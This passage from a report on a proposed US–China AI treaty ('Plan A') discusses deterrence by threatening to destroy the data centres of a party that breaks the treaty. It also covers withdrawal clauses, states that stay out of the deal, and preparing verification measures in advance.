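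Forethought doubts the threat would work under those conditions. Detection that takes several days may come too late, and the violator may have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the site. The more serious doubt is whether the victim would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it knows the other would retaliate. Under Plan A, a government that destroys its rival's data centres should expect to lose its own.

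By carrying out the threat, China would go from having a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. In 2040, under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Each would also have a reserve in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, and the American reserve would be ten times the Chinese one. China would carry out the threat only if its leaders still believed, perhaps a decade after signing, that a rushed superintelligence would be a disaster for everyone, including themselves.

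Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. The false-alarm rates of today's monitors show how reliable those systems would have to be. Baker and colleagues would instead require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which protects against mistakes and abuse but takes time. Forethought currently prefers to change the plan so that the parties stop building chips and factories and let capability grow slowly through better software. An intelligence explosion would then be slower if the deal failed. The parties could also switch to adding chips later, whereas nobody would want to destroy chips they had already built. The drawback is that better software, unlike chips, leaks to hidden projects.

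A more conventional form of deterrence already exists without a treaty. A state that knows where a rival's data centres are can attack their power supply or sabotage a training run, and some strategists expect the fear of such attacks to restrain everyone. But these attacks can't stop training at a site nobody has found, and a mistaken one could start a war.

The remaining response is to leave the treaty and start training again. The SALT I agreement allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in danger. In an AI treaty, the value of such notice depends on the stage, because each successive stage makes the agreement less burdensome but shortens the warning of a breach. During a shutdown, the other side can see seals broken and cables reconnected, and it might have weeks before a big cluster is running properly. Once the data centres have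 reopened for inference, the chips are powered and loaded with capable models, and a violator mainly needs to remove the monitors. When training is legal too, a violation may consist of a few changed lines of code.

### States that refuse to join

Plan A assumes that China would agree partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. That also gives the United States a reason to refuse. Forethought calculates that China would nearly catch up in computing under the plan, and it would get the best algorithms because everyone would. If the deal then broke down, China would be in a much stronger position than it is now. Forethought considers this a big worry but thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more.

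Amodei objects to a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the problem was solved. Lifland therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down.

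Pausing first avoids waiting for verification tools, but it lets China see the result before committing to anything. China could accept the head start and keep talking. That risk grows with the length of the pause, so the offer would presumably need a deadline, but then China would know how long it had to hold out.

Whether other countries need to join depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten says that including them in Plan A isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, though the plan would offer them data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. That is fair if the aim is to stop anyone overtaking the superpowers, but it is wrong for a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a country with 10,000 H100s can pass in three days. The superpowers could refuse to sell chips to a country that stayed out, but they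 would also have to deal with the chips it already had.

Harack and colleagues think states can verify a transfer of chips today if the sender is willing to tolerate the risk of misuse. But every data centre built as a reward for joining is another site to inspect, and it also complicates the threat of destruction. Forethought gives the example of a Europe that has caught up, with some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, and Europe and China together could attempt an intelligence explosion that the United States could not prevent.

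States that join may later leave. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the parties should plan to get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two. Better algorithms and chips suggest the same deadline, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, any state could be hiding the means to train one.

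Sudden crises have sometimes overcome this kind of reluctance. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001 as shocks that made governments cooperate deeply and fairly fast. A treaty signed after such a shock would have to rely on whatever verification tools were ready. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures in advance, and that national AI institutes work on the technology together. This would commit neither government to a limit, and the two could try joint measurements like those of 1988 on a few racks of chips before negotiating a treaty.
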